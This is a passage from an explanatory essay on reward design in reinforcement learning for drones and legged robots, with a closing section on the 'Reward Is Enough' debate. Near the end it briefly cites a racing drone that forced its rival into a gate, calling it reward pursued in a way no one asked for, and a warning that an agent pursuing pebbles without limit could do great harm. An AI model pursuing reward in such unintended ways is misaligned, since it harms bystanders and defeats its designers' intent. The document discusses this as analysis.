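Pasumarti and colleagues compared all four kinds of training by holding 50 simulated races between each pair of policies on each track. The policy trained with the sparse reward and a rival won 91% of its races on average. On the open tracks, it beat the drone trained alone with the dense reward in 100% of races on the figure of eight and 84% on the complex track. Its weakest results were on the open figure of eight, where it won 62% of races against the drone trained alone with the sparse reward and 66% against the one trained with a rival and the dense reward. The team attributes many of the races this policy did not win to opponents that collided with it or flew erratically.

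Adding a rival and an overtaking term to the dense reward did not fix its problems. These policies often lost more races than those trained alone, and they still failed on tracks with obstacles. Training against a rival helped when the reward left the drone free to choose its path. Both were needed on the complex track with obstacles, where a lone drone with the sparse reward also failed.

However, a rival adds a strong incentive to fly fast as well as moving traffic. Under the sparse reward, a lone drone loses little by flying a slow lap, but against a faster rival the same lap earns 30 points instead of 110. A third group could have separated these effects by flying alone with a bonus for beating a set lap time.

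The reward has no term for blocking, but in one real race the leading drone flew wide into a gate and forced the other into the frame. On the complex track in simulation, the drones averaged 5.9 metres per second against an active opponent and 5.3 after the opponent had crashed, when taking risks earned no extra reward.

The team then flew the policies on real 32-gram drones without further training. The competitive policy's average speed differed from its speed in simulation by 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76 for the policy trained alone with the dense reward. It also crashed less and was the only one to complete the figure of eight with obstacles. The researchers suspect that the rival made training more varied, but they did not test this.

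Each pairing had only three real races. On the complex track, the competitive policy won two against the drone trained alone with the dense reward and drew the third. On the figure of eight, it drew all three races against a policy that lost to everyone else. These races were draws because the opponent's odd flying made the competitive policy crash, twice when it had a clear lead. OpenAI's runner was also vulnerable to odd behaviour, in its case an opponent lying down.

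These results apply only partly to walking. A drone's policy doesn't have to discover a gait, because a conventional controller turns its commands for thrust and rotation into rotor speeds. Legged bodies often fail before they reach the first obstacle, so a reward given only at gates might leave the policy with nothing to learn from.

### Changing where the walker starts

Reda and colleagues tested simple simulated bodies with legs, changing one thing at a time. Besides the survival bonus, they varied several parts of the environment unrelated to terrain. The most informative is the range of starting poses. Episodes in the standard tasks start with every joint close to a neutral angle. The team instead drew each starting angle at random from a fraction κ of the joint's full range.

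In theory, changing the starting states should not change which action is best in any state, because the reward and the physics stay the same. A policy that could store the best action for every state would be the best one from any start, so differences in the results come from what the agent learned. The table shows average returns over ten seeds for policies trained on the starts they were tested on and for policies trained only on the standard, narrow starts.

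| Body | Test starts | Trained on the same starts | Trained on narrow starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | κ = 0.3 | 2,359 | 644 |
| Walker | κ = 0.5 | 1,793 | 199 |
| Walker | κ = 0.7 | 1,256 | 61 |
| Walker | κ = 1 | 585 | 10 |
| Hopper | κ = 0.3 | 1,358 | 761 |
| Ant | κ = 1 | 3,139 | 1,647 |
| Half-cheetah | κ = 1 | 2,002 | 2,118 |

The walker scored 2,459 when trained from a narrow range of starting poses. With the same ground and reward, training was almost useless once the starting poses could span half the range of joint angles. The half-cheetah's score fell by only about a quarter, from 2,808 to 2,118, with the widest range of starting poses. Reda and colleagues think the ant and the half-cheetah are less affected by the starting pose because they are stable after a fall and soon settle into similar positions.

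Wide starts also made most of the bodies learn more slowly and end with a lower return, because their early experience came from states that had little in common. Part of the lower return must come from the awkward poses themselves, since a body that starts badly twisted loses time recovering. The comparison does not include how well policies trained from wide starts do from a normal start, so it cannot show whether the walker became a worse runner or just had harder episodes.

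The walker's score also helps explain why a survival bonus of 5 produced a body that only balanced. If the 2,459 points include the default bonus of 1 for each of 1,000 steps, walking earns about 1.5 points per step on top of the bonus. At the team's discount factor of 0.99, a walk that ends in a fall then has to last about 50 steps to earn more than standing still, compared with about 150 steps when the bonus is 5. Walking without falling still earns more than standing under the larger bonus, so the best policy is unchanged, but it becomes much harder to reach.

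Starting episodes from a wide range of states can undo such a trap, as it did for the walker that stood still when its actions were target joint angles. Reda and colleagues used these wide starts, with κ = 0.3, for only the first 180,000 steps. Changing the environment can therefore fix a problem that looks like a bad reward.

Other settings that environment descriptions rarely mention mattered too. The walker and the hopper learned best when they chose a new action at every control step, the ant when it held each action for two steps, and the humanoid when it held each for three or four. Treating the time limit as an interruption, so that the algorithm still counts the rewards that would have followed, clearly improved results for the ant and the half-cheetah. The paper also cites Abdolhosseini (2019), who found that stronger motors gave higher returns and that below a certain strength the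 agent did not learn to walk.

The designers also chose these settings, which are not part of the reward, and a poor choice can ruin training. So even when the reward is simple, the designers may have supplied a lot of knowledge through the starting poses, the timing or the motors.

### Letting the body evolve

Designers can also build knowledge into the shape of the body. In *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) let the body adapt to the terrain. Like Sims, they evolved simulated creatures, but each creature also had to learn to move during its lifetime.

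1. The process starts with 576 random bodies, each with a round head and up to ten limbs.
2. Each body gets a new policy with random weights, which PPO trains for 5 million steps.
3. The algorithm picks four bodies at random and selects the one that moved forward best.
4. It makes a copy of that body with a small change, such as a longer limb or an extra pair of limbs, and trains the copy from scratch. The oldest body in the population then drops out.

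Each run trained about 4,000 bodies over roughly ten generations, and the team did three runs in each of three worlds. The first world was flat. The second had hills, steps and rubble, rearranged every episode. In the third, the creature also had to push a box to a goal across the same kind of terrain.

In the first two worlds, the reward was v − 0.001‖u‖², where v is forward speed and ‖u‖² is the effort penalty, as in DeepMind's formulas. Gupta and colleagues included no posture term because no one can write a suitable one for every possible body. They did need a termination rule, which ended an episode when the head fell below half its original height. Without the rule, almost all the creatures immediately dropped to the ground and moved like snakes.

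The terrain changed the bodies that evolved. On flat ground, some creatures fell forward continually and used a single limb on the head to catch and push themselves. On rough terrain, similar creatures had two symmetrical limbs on the head, which made them more stable. Bodies from rough terrain also tended to be longer and lower, and a larger share of them could stand without any control.

The researchers next tested whether these bodies were better for learning in general. They trained new policies for the ten best bodies from each world on eight unfamiliar tasks, with five seeds each. Six tasks tested agility or stability, such as running back and forth, climbing out of a bowl or moving up a slope, and two involved pushing a box or a ball.

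Bodies from rough terrain beat those from flat ground on five of the six movement tasks and did about as well on the two non-movement tasks. Bodies from the box-pushing world beat those from flat ground on seven of the eight tasks. With only a fifth of the training, bodies from both complex worlds had a larger advantage, which extended to every task. Since every policy started from scratch, the difference must come from the bodies.

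The comparison between flat and rough ground comes close to isolating the effect of terrain, because the reward, the termination rule and the amount of training were the same. The box-pushing world doesn't allow the effects of environment and reward to be separated, because its reward was for approaching the box and moving it towards the goal. Evolution there also selected for handling objects, which two of the test tasks required.

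These results extend the environmental explanation from policies to bodies. They also show one way a reward with few terms can work, since a posture term or survival bonus is less necessary when the body can stand without any control. Building a stable robot simplifies the reward in the same way.

### The missing test on legs

None of these experiments tested the same legged body with both simple and complex rewards on both uniform and varied terrain. Reda and colleagues varied one factor at a time. Gupta and colleagues changed the terrain and the reward together in their third environment. Fu and colleagues used an energy-based reward on both flat and bumpy ground, but did not train the same robot on both with a conventional reward.

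The 2022 comparison by Rudin and colleagues comes closest to varying environment and reward separately. They trained ANYmal, a legged robot, with three task rewards on five types of terrain. On slopes, the reward for speed did better than the reward for staying close to the target, but on gaps it did much worse. The drone experiment showed the same pattern. However, each policy trained on only one type of terrain, so the comparison covers the effect of terrain type but not of terrain variety. The three rewards also differed more in what they rewarded than in how many terms they had.

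A full test would keep the body, algorithm and termination rule fixed. It could combine three kinds of terrain (flat, a single type of obstacle, and a mixture) with three rewards (forward progress alone, progress with a few posture terms, and a reward with as many terms as is now common for robots). Researchers would have to score every policy by how often it crosses new obstacles, because returns from different rewards are not comparable. If skills such as jumping come mainly from the terrain, they should appear on the mixed terrain under all three rewards. If a short reward works only on certain terrain, the results for each reward should vary with the terrain.

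Ten seeds for each of the nine combinations would make 90 training runs. If each run took 20 minutes, as Rudin and colleagues needed for their level grid in 2021, the whole test would take about 30 hours on one graphics processor. Courses with jumps would probably take longer, but computing time no longer seems a good reason for the gap.

### Is reward enough?

*Reward Is Enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) makes a far more general version of the claim that simple rewards lead to complex behaviour in rich worlds. It proposes that maximising reward can account for every ability of natural and artificial intelligence. A reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), quotes one of the paper's main examples, in which an agent gets 1 point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent may need to recognise pebbles, understand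 tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and set up a company.

The pebble collector example is like DeepMind's obstacle course on a much larger scale. The reward can be stated in one sentence, and the tides, vehicles and people are all part of the environment. Despite the paper's title, most of what the agent has to learn comes from the environment.

The example also concerns an agent that succeeds in maximising its reward. It is plausible as a claim about the best policy, and the runner at the gap is a small instance of it, but it often fails to predict what a given algorithm will learn. In the POET experiments, the reward and the gap together required jumping, yet the walkers trained directly on the task froze at the edge.

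Another objection is that the thesis can explain any behaviour. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called it so vague as to be almost meaningless, and said that Silver and his co-authors repeat it without offering specific evidence. The charge of vagueness has some force, because every behaviour maximises some reward. Standing still, for example, maximises a reward for standing still. Locomotion experiments avoid this problem when researchers fix the reward formula before seeing what the agent learns, because the result can then count against their claim.

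Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward could be enough for some abilities, including learning and imitation. They mainly object to reducing reward to a single number. An agent usually has several aims, such as speed and safety, which designers combine in a weighted sum. This rules out some good compromises, as an invented example with three gaits shows.

| Gait | Speed score | Safety score | Total with equal weights |
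|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Timid | 0 | 10 | 5 |

If speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the reckless gait scores 10w, the timid one scores 10(1 − w), and the balanced one scores 4 whatever the weights. One of the extremes always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights makes the balanced gait score highest. A designer who wanted at least 3 points for each aim could not get that by adjusting the weights.

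Setting the reward to the lower of the two scores solves this case, because the balanced gait then wins 4 to 0. The example is therefore a stronger argument against weighted sums, the usual form of robot reward, than against single-number rewards in general. Vamplew and colleagues describe a harder case, strict priorities, where no gain in speed can make up for any loss of safety. They point out that no single number can represent such an ordering.

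Kordos and colleagues' robot exceeded its motor limits nearly four times as often when doing so incurred an ordinary penalty as when it risked losing all future reward. Putting future reward at risk gives safety something closer to priority, although the training algorithm still maximises one number.

In their reply, Vamplew and colleagues also note that evolution selects only for reproduction, but animals have separate drives for food, water, company and the avoidance of pain. They grant that an agent with one external reward might develop several internal ones in the same way, but consider it more practical for designers to build in several aims from the start. Designers of walking robots have mostly gone in that direction, with reward terms for the task, the motors and the feet, though they still add the terms together.

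Vamplew and colleagues also question whether anyone could write the right reward. One can describe a squirrel's behaviour as maximising a reward for survival, but that description doesn't help an engineer design a reward that produces that behaviour. They also warn that a machine that pursued pebbles without limit could do great harm. The drone that pushed its rival into a gate is a mild example of an agent pursuing reward in a way that no one asked for.

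Both sides have since developed their positions. Three of the critics, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, returned to the subject in a 2022 post, *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, whose title emphasizes whether a general AI would do what people want. In later lecture slides, Sutton lists reward as the second of four steps by which AI has come to rely on experience. In the last two steps, an agent builds its picture of the present situation from experience and treats knowledge as prediction. On that account, reward defines the goal, and the agent needs other mechanisms to reach it.

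In 2025, Silver and Sutton argued that AI should move from training on human knowledge to learning from its own experience, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, is pursuing this idea. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that it is valued at $5 billion and wants to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. The valuation is evidence of investors' confidence but only weak evidence for the hypothesis. Unlike walking, games also come with a definition of winning.

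Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed argue in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it has learned. If they are right, no generated terrain will be rich enough to teach a robot everything it needs before it leaves the simulator. Still, a fixed policy can handle some conditions it never met in training, since Lee and colleagues' ANYmal walked through mud and snow after training only on rigid ground.
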